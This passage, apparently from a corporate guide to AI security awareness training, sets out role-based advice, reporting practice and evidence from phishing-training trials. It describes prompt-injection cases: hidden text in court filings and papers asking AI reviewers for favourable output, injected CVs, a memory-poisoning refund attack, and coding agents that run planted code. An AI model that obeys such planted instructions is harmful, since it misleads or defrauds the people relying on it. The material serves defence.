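Staff may also not know how to report an AI problem. In *When technology is not enough* (2025), researchers interviewed employees at a safety-critical industrial organisation. Most felt safe reporting incidents and knew about the "report phishing" button in Outlook, but most were unsure how to report anything else, or what was worth reporting. The study could understate fear of reporting, since people who feel safe may be more willing to give interviews. Staff are likely to be similarly unsure about AI problems,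 because an odd summary from an assistant doesn't clearly count as phishing.

The best evidence on what increases reporting comes from employees' actual behaviour. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed a company for 15 months after it gave 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept using it throughout, with no significant sign of fatigue. Some were always told the result of their report, while others were told only when they had reported a legitimate email by mistake. Positive feedback led employees to report more. The study didn't test whether blame affects reporting, but it supports making reporting easy and replying to every report. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, also finds that simpler reporting helps, and that less experienced employees are less likely to report phishing.

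A company could apply this to AI by giving staff one button or phone number for reporting anything odd an assistant does, and by thanking people who report even when the cause is harmless. It can promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly and still discipline someone who deliberately sells customer data. Without that promise, an employee who has uploaded the wrong spreadsheet has a reason to delete the chat and tell nobody.

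## What each role needs to know

Few employees need every habit described so far. Someone whose assistant can only draft text doesn't need practice at approving payments, and a programmer whose agent runs commands needs more than a reminder to check citations. Four questions about a person's tools show which lessons matter:

1. What outside material does the AI read?
2. What data can it reach?
3. What can it do?
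4. Who relies on the output?

If strangers can write text that the AI reads, the employee needs to know when to check the original message. What the employee should keep out of the AI or disconnect from it depends on the data it can reach. If the AI can send messages, make payments, delete data or run code, the employee needs to practice refusing and stopping its actions. How carefully the employee should check the output depends on who will rely on it.

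For example, a purchasing clerk's assistant reads suppliers' emails, can open the clerk's mailbox and the purchasing folder, and writes drafts. Colleagues in finance pay suppliers based on the clerk's summaries. The clerk therefore needs to know how to verify changed bank details, check a figure and report anything odd. The clerk doesn't need a lesson on approval prompts until the day the company lets the assistant send email. An administrator should answer the second and third questions, because the clerk may not know what the connector can open.

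Knowing which model a tool uses doesn't answer these questions, because the same model can resist attacks in one activity and fail in another. In tests that VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding task. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both resisted all 140 attacks in browser tasks, but attacks planted in a coding agent's skills (files of reusable instructions) succeeded up to 100% of the time, so a trainer can't tell staff that either coding or browsing is safe in general.

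### Typical answers for eight roles

| Role | Outside material | Data within reach | What the AI can do | Who relies on it | Likeliest serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office staff | Emails, web pages, shared files | Own mailbox and files, overshared folders | Draft, sometimes send | Colleagues | A false statement that others act on |
| Executives and their PAs | Emails and invitations from anyone | Deals, pay, board papers | Draft, send and schedule in the executive's name | The board, investors, all staff | A secret reaches the wrong person |
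| Finance | Invoices, supplier emails, payment references | Accounts, bank details, payroll | Prepare payments and reports | Suppliers, auditors, managers | A payment to the wrong account |
| Recruitment | CVs, cover letters, applicants' websites | Applicants' personal details | Score, rank and reply | Applicants, hiring managers | A distorted shortlist |
| Customer service | Customers' messages and attachments | Customer and order records | Reply, issue refunds | Customers | A false promise |
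| Legal, research and consulting | Opponents' filings, papers, websites | Clients' documents | Search and draft | Courts, clients, readers | A false citation or a misread source |
| Software developers | Other people's code and bug reports | Source code, passwords, keys | Run commands, change code | Everyone who uses the software | The agent runs harmful code |
| Agent builders and administrators | Whatever the agent's users receive | Everything the connectors cover | Everything they switch on | Every user of the agent | More access than the job needs |

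The table describes common arrangements, which a company should replace with its own. Researchers have tested coding agents far more closely than other office uses, so the advice for developers is based on direct evidence. Advice for some other roles relies more on individual cases and on tests of general-purpose assistants.

### General office staff, executives and PAs

If OWASP's incident record is representative, general office staff are more likely to pass on a mistake than to meet an attacker. Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarise a landlord's notice about building work. According to the notice, the car park will close on Monday, but in the summary it is the whole building. The manager forwards the summary and 60 people stay at home. The manager could have caught the mistake in less than a minute by opening the notice and reading the one sentence that everybody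 would act on. Office staff also need to use the company's account for work and report anything odd that the assistant does.

Executives have more to lose from a data-boundary failure because their accounts have access to so much. A PA (personal assistant) often has access to the executive's mailbox too, so one connector may give the AI access to both mailboxes. Suppose a PA asks the AI for an agenda for a meeting with the company's bank. The AI draws on an email that seems relevant and adds "handover to the new finance director", but nobody has told the bank that the current one is leaving. The item is true, so an accuracy check wouldn't catch it. Before anything leaves the company, the PA should also check for facts the recipient isn't supposed to have.

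Executives should also welcome calls from employees who want to confirm a request made in their name. Criminals impersonate chief executives, as in the invoice campaign that Sublime observed. If an executive snaps at a caller, employees are less likely to call about the next request, which may be fraudulent.

### Finance and recruitment

In finance, planted text in an invoice or an ordinary fabrication can lead to a payment to the wrong account. Suppose an accounts clerk asks an AI assistant for a list of the day's payments, and one line gives a new account for a regular supplier, followed by "confirmed by phone". The assistant can't make phone calls, so a criminal may have put the phrase in an email, or the model may have added it because notes about bank details often include it. Either way, the clerk should call the supplier on a known number, take the account number from the supplier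 record and have a second person approve any change.

Recruiters probably come across hidden text more often than most staff, because every applicant has a reason to try it and it costs nothing. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites research that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs. At that rate, a vacancy with 300 applicants would have about three. Over 90% of them contain keywords and no commands, according to Walsh (2026) in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. If both figures hold, fewer than one CV in 1,000 contains a hidden command, but hidden keywords can still raise an applicant's score.

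Suppose a screening tool gives a warehouse applicant top marks for forklift experience, but the recruiter can't find the word "forklift" on the page. It helps to ask the tool for the passage behind each high score and then look for it in the CV. Recruiters should also read some of the rejected CVs, because an applicant whom the tool has wrongly marked down won't appear on the shortlist. A person should make every decision to reject. The recruiter shouldn't assume that the forklift applicant cheated, since a CV template or a paid CV writer may have added hidden text. Employers need one rule for such cases so that all recruiters treat them the same way.

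### Customer service

The best-documented failure of a support bot is still Air Canada's false promise about bereavement fares, which involved no attacker. An AI could easily make a similar mistake about a warranty. A customer asks whether it covers a second-hand washing machine and the AI drafts a yes, but the warranty covers only the first owner. Support staff should check any statement about price, refunds, safety or eligibility against the current policy before sending it.

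There is less evidence of real attacks on support bots. Researchers ran the tests on Bunq's banking assistant and on agents connected to web forms. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a help-desk agent that reads a customer's receipt. The receipt contains an instruction, in tiny text, to remember that this customer's refunds above $500 need no checks. Six weeks later, in a separate conversation, the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.

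Chu made up this example, so it isn't evidence that such thefts happen. It does show why transcript reviews might miss one, since each conversation looks routine by itself. Nobody can expect a support worker to find microscopic text in a receipt, but the worker can compare a refund with the order record and ignore the agent's notes about what the customer is entitled to. If the customer or the agent mentions an earlier agreement that isn't in the record, the worker should pass the case to a supervisor. A refund limit in the payment software still works when everyone has missed the warning signs.

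### Legal, research and consulting staff

For people who write for courts and clients, the most likely failure is a citation that doesn't exist or doesn't support the argument, so they need the full procedure for checking citations. They also work with documents from people who want to influence them.

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* describes tiny white text in the document that instructed any AI model reviewing it to produce output that agreed with the filing and to help reverse a clerk's decision against the plaintiff. The law firm Ifrah Law says this is apparently the first confirmed prompt injection aimed at an American court.

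The hidden text couldn't have worked on the court, which doesn't use AI to process documents, as 404 Media reports. The judge, Walter Spader, noticed an odd white space while working on paper, according to Walsh. In a decision that JetStream Security dates to 6 August, Spader compared the hidden text to an improper private approach to the court. Thomson Reuters explains that the text was an attempt to influence the case without the other side seeing it. The plaintiff responded by hiding more messages in later filings. The plaintiff must now file printed copies only, according to a report quoted in a reader's comment under a blog post by Schneier (2026).

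In the Connecticut case, the opposing lawyers were more plausible victims than the judge. Suppose a junior lawyer asks an AI how strong an opponent's motion is and gets the answer that it is hard to rebut. If hidden text in the motion caused that answer, the firm may settle a case it could have won. The Connecticut case doesn't show whether a current model would follow such text, because there is no record of anyone giving the filing to one before the judge found the text.

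A Brazilian court fined two lawyers for using white text to tell the court's AI tools not to challenge their petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). Researchers face a similar problem. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes a report of hidden prompts in 17 papers, some of which asked AI readers for "a positive review only".

Staff should read an opponent's main argument in the original before relying on an AI's opinion of it. Holland & Hart, a law firm, also recommends examining the text that software extracts from a filing, including the layer of text behind the image in a PDF. A quick way to check for hidden text is to copy the document into a plain-text editor, where white or tiny letters look like all the others. Holland & Hart advises firms to check their own filings in the same way. An old template or a client's document may contain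 text that nobody at the firm has seen, and the firm might have to explain it to a judge.

### Software developers

A coding agent reads a project's files, runs commands on the programmer's computer and changes code that other people will use. If planted text gets it to run harmful code, that code has whatever access the programmer has.

Chu says attacks on coding agents succeed 50 to 80% of the time, citing *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026). That paper reviews other people's research, with no experiments of its own, and doesn't contain the figure. It does repeat a range of 41 to 84% from a 2025 study, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe again in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026). They planted 314 instructions in rule files, which give an agent a project's coding conventions. They then gave normal work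 to two popular coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and recorded the commands the tools ran. The tested versions are more than a year old, so the range is a poor guide to a current product.

Attack success rates published in 2026 range from under 1% to over 60%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 2.51% of attack attempts in coding scenarios succeeded. Anthropic's June figure for Claude Fable 5 was 0.41%, according to Digital Applied (2026). Attacks in *CARI* (2026) succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

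Part of the difference is due to older and smaller models, and Saban points out that the high published rates are concentrated among retired models. Success also depends on what the attacker asks for. In *CARI*, attempts to change file permissions never worked on Codex or Claude Code, but attempts to install an untrusted package worked at least 93% of the time. Programmers install packages every day, so the request looks like ordinary work. Attackers can also exceed a low average success rate, as Anthropic's longer-trained attacker did against Opus 5.

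The most useful result for training concerns what the developer asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added data-stealing code to copies of 20 real projects and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times.

| Developer's request | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
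| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests means running whatever is in the test files, and agents seem to assume that they don't need to inspect those files. Asking for tests to be run was also the riskiest request with the other agents and models that Zhu and colleagues tried. Written security rules made the agents warn the user more often, but many warnings came after the code had run, and the number of successful attacks didn't fall significantly.

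Reading the code first isn't enough either. Clubic's *GitHub piégé* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's researchers in which every file in the project passed code review. The harmful part arrived from outside only when the project ran. Udinmwen's *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (2026) reports that Claude Code triggered it while trying to fix an error. A developer could encounter the same trap in a sample project from a tutorial or a test from a fake employer.

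Real attempts to plant instructions for coding agents appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for text that agents receive but people can't see on the page. They confirmed 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of these tried to steal passwords or other secrets. They then tested all 43 on five recent models. Four of the models never followed the planted instructions, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest, followed them in eight of the attacks.

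Both researchers work for Radware, a security company that has little to gain from finding that attacks are rare. Their count is still a minimum, because it excludes visible instructions and anything planted in the code itself. The risk is also uneven, as nineteen of the attacks targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies.

Above all, developers need to open unfamiliar projects in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine without passwords or keys, before an agent installs anything or runs tests. They also need to treat rule files and skills with the same suspicion as unknown software. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 published skills that found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, and anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill.

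Developers should also refuse any package or command that the task doesn't call for, even if it comes from a familiar username. In November, attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to propose changes to 61,764 projects, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. An AI agent may well read these proposals, although the campaign wasn't aimed specifically at agents.

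### People who build or administer agents

Builders and administrators decide how much damage everyone else's mistakes can do. Their most likely mistake is giving an agent more access than its job requires. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) describes one example, a flaw called GitLost that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. An agent handled public bug reports but could also read all of an organisation's private projects. A stranger could write a report that led the agent to post private material in a public comment. Cross reports no confirmed use of the flaw by attackers. An office could make the same mistake by letting the agent that answers its web enquiries search the whole customer database.

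Nakibly and Babo recommend that an agent that sorts bug reports should be able to read them and add labels, but should have no passwords and no unnecessary power to change code or run commands. They also warn against letting anything through a security check on a model's verdict alone. On one Microsoft project, someone planted a note saying that the report had already passed review and telling the sorting agent to approve it.

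Removing all hidden comments stopped every attack in their replay, but it would also break legitimate uses. Two-thirds of the hidden text for AI that they found on GitHub, outside projects' introductory pages, came from projects coordinating their own agents. They suggest removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and software write. An agent also has to check who wrote a hidden note before acting on it, since anyone who can comment can imitate one.

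Choosing a model also involves a trade-off. The only model that obeyed the attacks was small and fast, which makes it attractive for a job that runs on every incoming message. Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed none of them, but it returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs, compared with six when the researchers removed the hidden text. A planted instruction can therefore stop the work even when no data is stolen.

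Administrators should write down their answers to the four questions before switching an agent on, and again whenever they add a connector. They should separate agents that read strangers' messages from agents that can open private data, and make sure someone who can switch each agent off is always available.

### Two sample cards

Each card below fits on one screen. The company adds its own phone number.

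Finance staff need to know that their AI tool reads text that strangers wrote, and that its summaries can be wrong. Before paying a new or changed account, they should call the supplier on a number from our existing records, never one from the email or summary. They should take account numbers from our supplier record and amounts from the invoice, ask a second person to approve every change of bank details, and keep passwords and bank security codes out of the tool. If the tool shows a task or approval they can't find in the original message, they should not pay. They should keep the chat and call security on [number], and they don't have to work out what went wrong first.

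**Developers using coding agents**

Your agent can run harmful code from a project that looks clean. Open unfamiliar projects in an isolated environment without passwords, keys or customer data before the agent installs anything or runs tests. Use only rule files and skills from our approved list, and check who publishes a new package before you allow it. Refuse any command that your task doesn't explain, and review test and set-up files as carefully as other code. If the agent runs something unexpected, stop it and cut the environment's network connection. Keep the environment and its log, and call security on [number]. From another computer, replace any keys the agent could read.

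Neither card mentions prompt injection, because the employee does the same thing whatever the cause. The developers' card starts with isolation because written security rules did little to stop the attacks in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The company has to supply the isolated environment and the approved list before it issues this card, or developers will reasonably ignore the lines that mention them.

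### When roles overlap or change

Jobs don't divide neatly by role. A recruiter may also pay agencies' invoices, and a marketing analyst may use a coding agent to build a small website. Tools also change, so a course designed for each job title would soon be out of date. A product update, for example, can turn an assistant that only drafted emails into one that sends them.

Training should follow what a person's tools can do rather than their job title. A marketing analyst who uses a coding agent needs the developers' card, and a recruiter who pays invoices needs the finance card. The easiest time to hand over a card is when an administrator grants access to a tool, since the card can go out with the login details. If an update gives a tool a new ability, everyone who uses it should get the matching card.

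A job title is still a useful shortcut. Most people in accounts payable have similar tools, so a company can give them all the finance card without interviewing each one. The title also helps with the fourth question. Two employees may have identical assistants, but the one who writes to a regulator needs to check the output to a very different standard from the one who writes the staff newsletter.

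Someone has to keep a list of who has which tools. In a company of 20 people it fits on one page, and a large company can use its existing records of software access. An employee who does several jobs could end up with four cards and not read any of them, so it's better to merge them into one that starts with whatever can move money, run code or send private information out.

### What no role should have to judge

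No employee should have to decide whether a model is secure. Even specialists who run hundreds of attacks get different answers for the same model in different settings, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. An employee who has used an assistant for a year without trouble has learned very little about its security. An administrator can check and limit what an agent can reach, but doing so doesn't show that the model is secure. Companies should leave that assessment to people with the time and equipment to test the model, and should limit the agent's access even if the test results are good.

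Staff also shouldn't have to diagnose attacks. If a clerk sees a strange summary, reporting it is enough. In Nakibly and Babo's study, an OpenAI model labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks. After examining each item, the project around it and sometimes its code, human reviewers counted only 32 of them as attacks. A clerk looking at one summary has much less information than those reviewers had.

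No one outside the security team should test an attack on a live system, because the agent may actually send the data. A company's only protection should not be one employee who approves dozens of actions a day.

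## Keeping awareness training short and testing whether it works

The cards for finance staff and developers fit on one screen because they leave out the company's binding rules and software settings. A company needs those too, but an employee who has just seen a strange payment request shouldn't have to search through definitions and sanctions to find out what to do.

### Policy, technical controls and awareness

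A policy sets binding rules, their exceptions and the sanctions for breaking them. Technical controls are limits that the company's systems enforce. Security awareness training teaches people what to notice and how to respond. Companies need some of each to manage most risks.

| Subject | Policy | Technical control | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved AI tools | Which tools staff may use, and who can grant exceptions | Company laptops block personal AI accounts | Use the company account, and ask before trying another tool |
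| Changed bank details | Two people must approve every change | The payment software requires the second approval | Call the supplier on a number from existing records |
| Agents that send email | Which teams may use them, and who answers for the messages | The agent can write only to approved addresses | Read the recipient's address and the text before approving |

*Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), a NIST guide for US federal agencies, gives sample policy statements. One suspends or withholds a user's access if they don't finish training within 24 hours of getting an account. Another disables the accounts of staff who miss refresher training, unless a security manager grants a waiver. These statements belong in a policy because they contain a deadline, a sanction and an exception. The login system can enforce them, and nobody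 needs to study them in a course.

A policy needs exact wording because the company may discipline somebody under it. That makes it hard to use as advice. Here is an invented clause on approved tools:

> Personnel must not submit information classified Internal or higher to any generative AI service not listed in Schedule B, or to a Schedule B service through an account the Company does not manage, unless the Information Security Officer has given prior written authorisation. Breaching this clause may lead to disciplinary action.

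For most staff, two sentences are enough:

> Use Copilot through your company account for work, and never use a personal AI account. If Copilot can't do the job, ask the IT help desk before you try another tool.

The employee no longer has to find Schedule B or remember what "Internal" covers. The short version is slightly stricter than the clause, which allows public information in any tool. The extra strictness is fine for advice, as long as the company disciplines people only under the policy. A card that allowed something the policy forbids would be worse, because staff who followed it would break a rule. The owner of the policy should therefore read each card before it goes out.

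### Deciding what to teach

A lesson belongs in awareness training if it passes three tests:

1. The person will meet the situation.
2. The person can do something about it at that moment.
3. No system could do it for them.

Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details passes all three tests. Accounts clerks see requests to change these details, a call takes a few minutes, and software can't tell whether the supplier has really changed banks. A warning about harmful rule files fails the first test for clerks because they never open such files.

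Looking for invisible text fails the second test for someone who receives 200 emails a day, but it may pass for a lawyer with one important motion to check.

The lesson "Don't paste card numbers into the assistant" mostly fails the third test, because a filter can detect and block card numbers. Staff still need to learn that a client's agreement may restrict who can see a price list, because a filter can't easily detect that restriction.

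The third test depends on what a system could do, which may be more than the company's present systems do. A company without a filter for card numbers has to teach the rule for now, but it should also name someone to install the filter and set a date. Otherwise, the training may permanently replace the filter. Ten minutes of training for each of 5,000 employees takes more than 800 working hours, so training is less cheap than it looks beside new software.

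### Keeping it current when products change monthly

A course that shows every button in an AI product will soon be out of date. Most of the advice on the cards, such as calling a known number and opening the source, doesn't depend on the product and will still apply after the next update. Other details may change, such as where to disconnect a mailbox. It helps to put menus, screenshots and retention periods on a separate page with an owner and a date.

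The administrator can then check each month's product changes against the four questions that decide which card a person needs. Most updates won't change the answers, so staff don't need to hear about them. When an update does change an answer, the tool's users need the matching card and a short message that day, such as "From today the assistant can send email. Check the full address and the text before you approve a message."

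NIST's guide supports this approach by allowing for short one-off sessions, in addition to regular training, after a security incident, an audit finding or a change in the rules. A company could also remove an old line from a card whenever it adds a new one, so that the card doesn't slowly become another policy document.

### What trials of security training found

Short training can still be ineffective. The trials described here tested phishing training, in which an employer sends staff harmless imitations of scam emails and teaches those who fall for them.

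Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months, using ten different emails. It had divided staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, an approach called embedded training. The pages differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email the person had just clicked. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error page.

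The share of people who clicked was on average 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. Across the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. If 1,000 people received one such email, training would prevent about 17 clicks and leave about 120. The researchers also report that trained people were 9.5% less likely to click, after adjusting for factors such as which emails people received. This relative figure sounds much more impressive, but it describes the same small benefit.

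The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. A fake Outlook password notice was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

One reason for the small effect is that few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive session were later 19% less likely to click than those who were given one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a static page of text without questions did no better than those who left it.

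UC San Diego Health also requires a security course every year. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue, so there is no sign that a recent course helps. But the course dates weren't random, and because everyone had to take the course, the comparison can't show how staff would behave if they had never taken it.

An earlier and longer trial found that training can do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the study of the reporting button, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun also tested more than 14,000 employees with eight simulated phishing emails each. Half were shown a page of optional training whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also took more of the dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 compared with 2,155).

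A survey afterwards suggested one possible reason, that staff relied on the company to catch the next bad email. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The researchers stress that they tested one way of delivering optional training, and compulsory training might work differently.

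Warnings worked much better. Employees who saw a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for those who saw none. Listing the reasons for suspicion in the warning made no significant difference. The company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise. Still, a warning has the advantage of appearing when the person needs it. An AI assistant could show a similar warning, such as "This summary contains new bank details. Call the supplier before you pay."

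The same trial gives the best reason to teach staff to report suspicious emails. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of an email, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and very probably at least one would do so within five minutes. About 68% of reports were accurate. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day.

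Lain and others returned to the subject in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues' summary, embedded training brought small improvements, but people who received it did no better than people who only got an email that warned of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists, which is another reason to keep training short.

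### The case that training works better than this

KnowBe4, which sells security training, supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, its employee Roger Grimes replied that such studies are limited and don't follow the company's recommendation to run training and simulated phishing at least once a month. Grimes, who admits to having a bias, reports that KnowBe4's customers start with more than 30% of people clicking and end with under 5%.

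KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* (2023) covers more than 32 million users and 493 million simulated emails, far more data than any of the trials. But the fall from 30% to 5% among its customers doesn't show what would have happened without training. UC San Diego Health's results ranged from 30.8% to 1.8% depending on the email, so switching to emails that are easier to spot could produce a fall that large even if nobody learned anything. Staff may also come to recognise the style of the exercises. A randomly chosen control group that received the same emails without the training would show whether the training caused the fall.

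Grimes's point about frequency is partly fair. UC San Diego Health sent its emails about once a month, but only people who clicked received the embedded training, and most of them closed the page quickly. The trial therefore tested training as many employers run it, which may be much less effective than the best training. Grimes is also right that filters miss some attacks, so people will always have to deal with a few.

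Some researchers who don't sell training have also found larger effects. Ho and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which volunteers got much better at recognising phishing, in one case after 15 minutes of training. They also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents, though such organisations may well have better security in other ways. The laboratory results are compatible with the workplace trials if training helps people who pay attention to it and most employees don't pay attention.

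These results come from phishing, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is close when an assistant's summary contains a false payment request, because the employee again has to doubt a message and call someone. It is weaker for fabrication, because a false citation isn't written to hurry or frighten anyone, and an employee may have to check citations all day instead of spotting one bad email a month.

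Data entry differs again, because the employee starts the process and often knows the rule. Someone who pastes a contract into a personal account to save an hour probably needs a better approved tool more than another lesson. For all three problems, a company should expect only modest gains from telling people to be careful, and put more of its effort into timely reminders and easy reporting.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act expect

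NIST's guide is written for US federal agencies, but other organisations can choose to follow it. It reserves the term "role-based training" for people with significant security or privacy duties, such as security managers and incident responders, so a card about CVs for recruiters doesn't count. But Merritt and colleagues also advise matching all training material to the person's role, so giving recruiters and accountants different cards fits the guide. People who administer agents often hold special access rights, and the guide calls for additional training for anyone with such rights.

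The guide illustrates how to write a learning goal with an example about approved AI tools. By the end of the training, the learner should be able to open an approved tool and use it for something relevant to their job. An employer can check this by watching the learner do it, but can't tell from a signed AI policy whether someone has the skill.

Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally required companies that provide AI systems or use them in their work to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, replaced this with a duty for these companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company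 and particularly burdened small ones.

The duty still covers a small firm that only uses a chatbot, and it extends to contractors who use AI on the firm's behalf. The measures must take account of what people already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, companies don't need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. The regulator recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it took and who took part, and refreshing training when systems change. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if somebody suffers harm.

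Older advice on Article 4 needs some care. The European Commission's 2025 *AI literacy questions and answers* explains the stricter duty, but its warning that asking staff to read a product's instructions may not be enough is still sensible. Covington's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*, a law firm's summary from the same period, gives 3 August 2026 as the date national authorities start enforcing the article.

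Short cards that match people's work, with a dated record of who received them, seem to fit the amended duty well. The law doesn't require an hour-long course or proof that the training changed anyone's behaviour, so a company that wants to know whether behaviour changed has to measure it itself.

### Why completion rates mislead

Many companies judge training by the share of staff who finish it. That figure is easy to collect, and a regulator may ask for it, but it doesn't measure whether the training works. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7% of employees were up to date with the annual security course, but how recently they had taken it made no clear difference to how often they clicked on simulated phishing links.

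A company can also raise its completion rate without teaching anyone anything. If it threatens to lock accounts, the last few people will complete the training, but they may click through the slides while doing something else. Merritt and colleagues say that measures must go beyond compliance and include changes in behaviour. Four such measures are fairly easy to collect.

| Measure | How to collect it | What can distort it |
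|---|---|---|
| Time to first report | Count the minutes from the start of a harmless exercise to the first report | Staff may be in meetings or asleep |
| Share of exercises reported | Divide the number of people who report by the number who received the exercise | An obvious fake will get more reports than a subtle one |
| Errors caught | Put known errors in a practice document and count how many each person finds | People check more carefully when they know it is a test |
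| False alarms | Count the correct statements that people mark as wrong | An easy document will produce few |

The last two belong together, because someone who marks every sentence as wrong will catch every error.

For example, a team could prepare a two-page market summary with 30 claims and a folder of sources. Ten of the claims are wrong. Some cite a report that doesn't exist, some cite a real report that doesn't support them, and others use last year's figure. Each employee gets 30 minutes to find them. If most people find the invented reports but miss the old figures, the next card should include a reminder to check the date of the source. The team should label the summary clearly and keep it out of any folder an assistant can search, or the false claims may turn up in real work.

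An exercise on planted instructions can use a mock-up of an assistant's summary with a false payment task in it. Staff can practise noticing the task and calling the supplier without anyone attacking a live system. NIST's guide says that phishing exercises should not be punitive or single out an employee for how they responded, and the same should apply to this exercise.

### How many people a fair test needs

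Suppose 10% of finance staff approve the false payment task, and the company wants to know whether a new card would reduce that to 8%. It gives the card to a randomly chosen half of the staff, runs the exercise with everyone, and then gives the card to the other half. Both halves must get the same task, because an easier task for the half with the card would make the card look more effective than it is.

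Chance alone will produce some difference between the groups. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a significant difference when the training does nothing (5% significance). They also want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). In the standard formula, these two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)²

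This is 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group and 6,400 in total. Few companies have that many finance staff.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 people per group, but detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500. Even at UC San Diego Health, where each group had about 3,950 people, the researchers planned their study around a difference of five percentage points.

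A company with 250 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the failure rate fell from 10% to below 4%. If 25 people fail in one group and 20 in the other, chance could easily explain the difference. A training company could correctly report that fall as a 20% reduction in risk, but it would be very weak evidence that the training worked.

Teammates are likely to show each other the card, which would make the two groups more alike. The company can avoid this by assigning whole teams at random, but then it needs even more people, because teammates tend to behave similarly.

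Counting how many errors each person finds in a practice document takes far fewer people, because each person produces a score rather than just a pass or fail. Suppose staff find five of the ten errors on average, and about two-thirds of them find between three and seven. Detecting an improvement from five to six would then take about 63 people per group. A company with 130 suitable employees could run that test in an afternoon. Repeating it three months later, with a new document of similar difficulty, would show whether the improvement had lasted.
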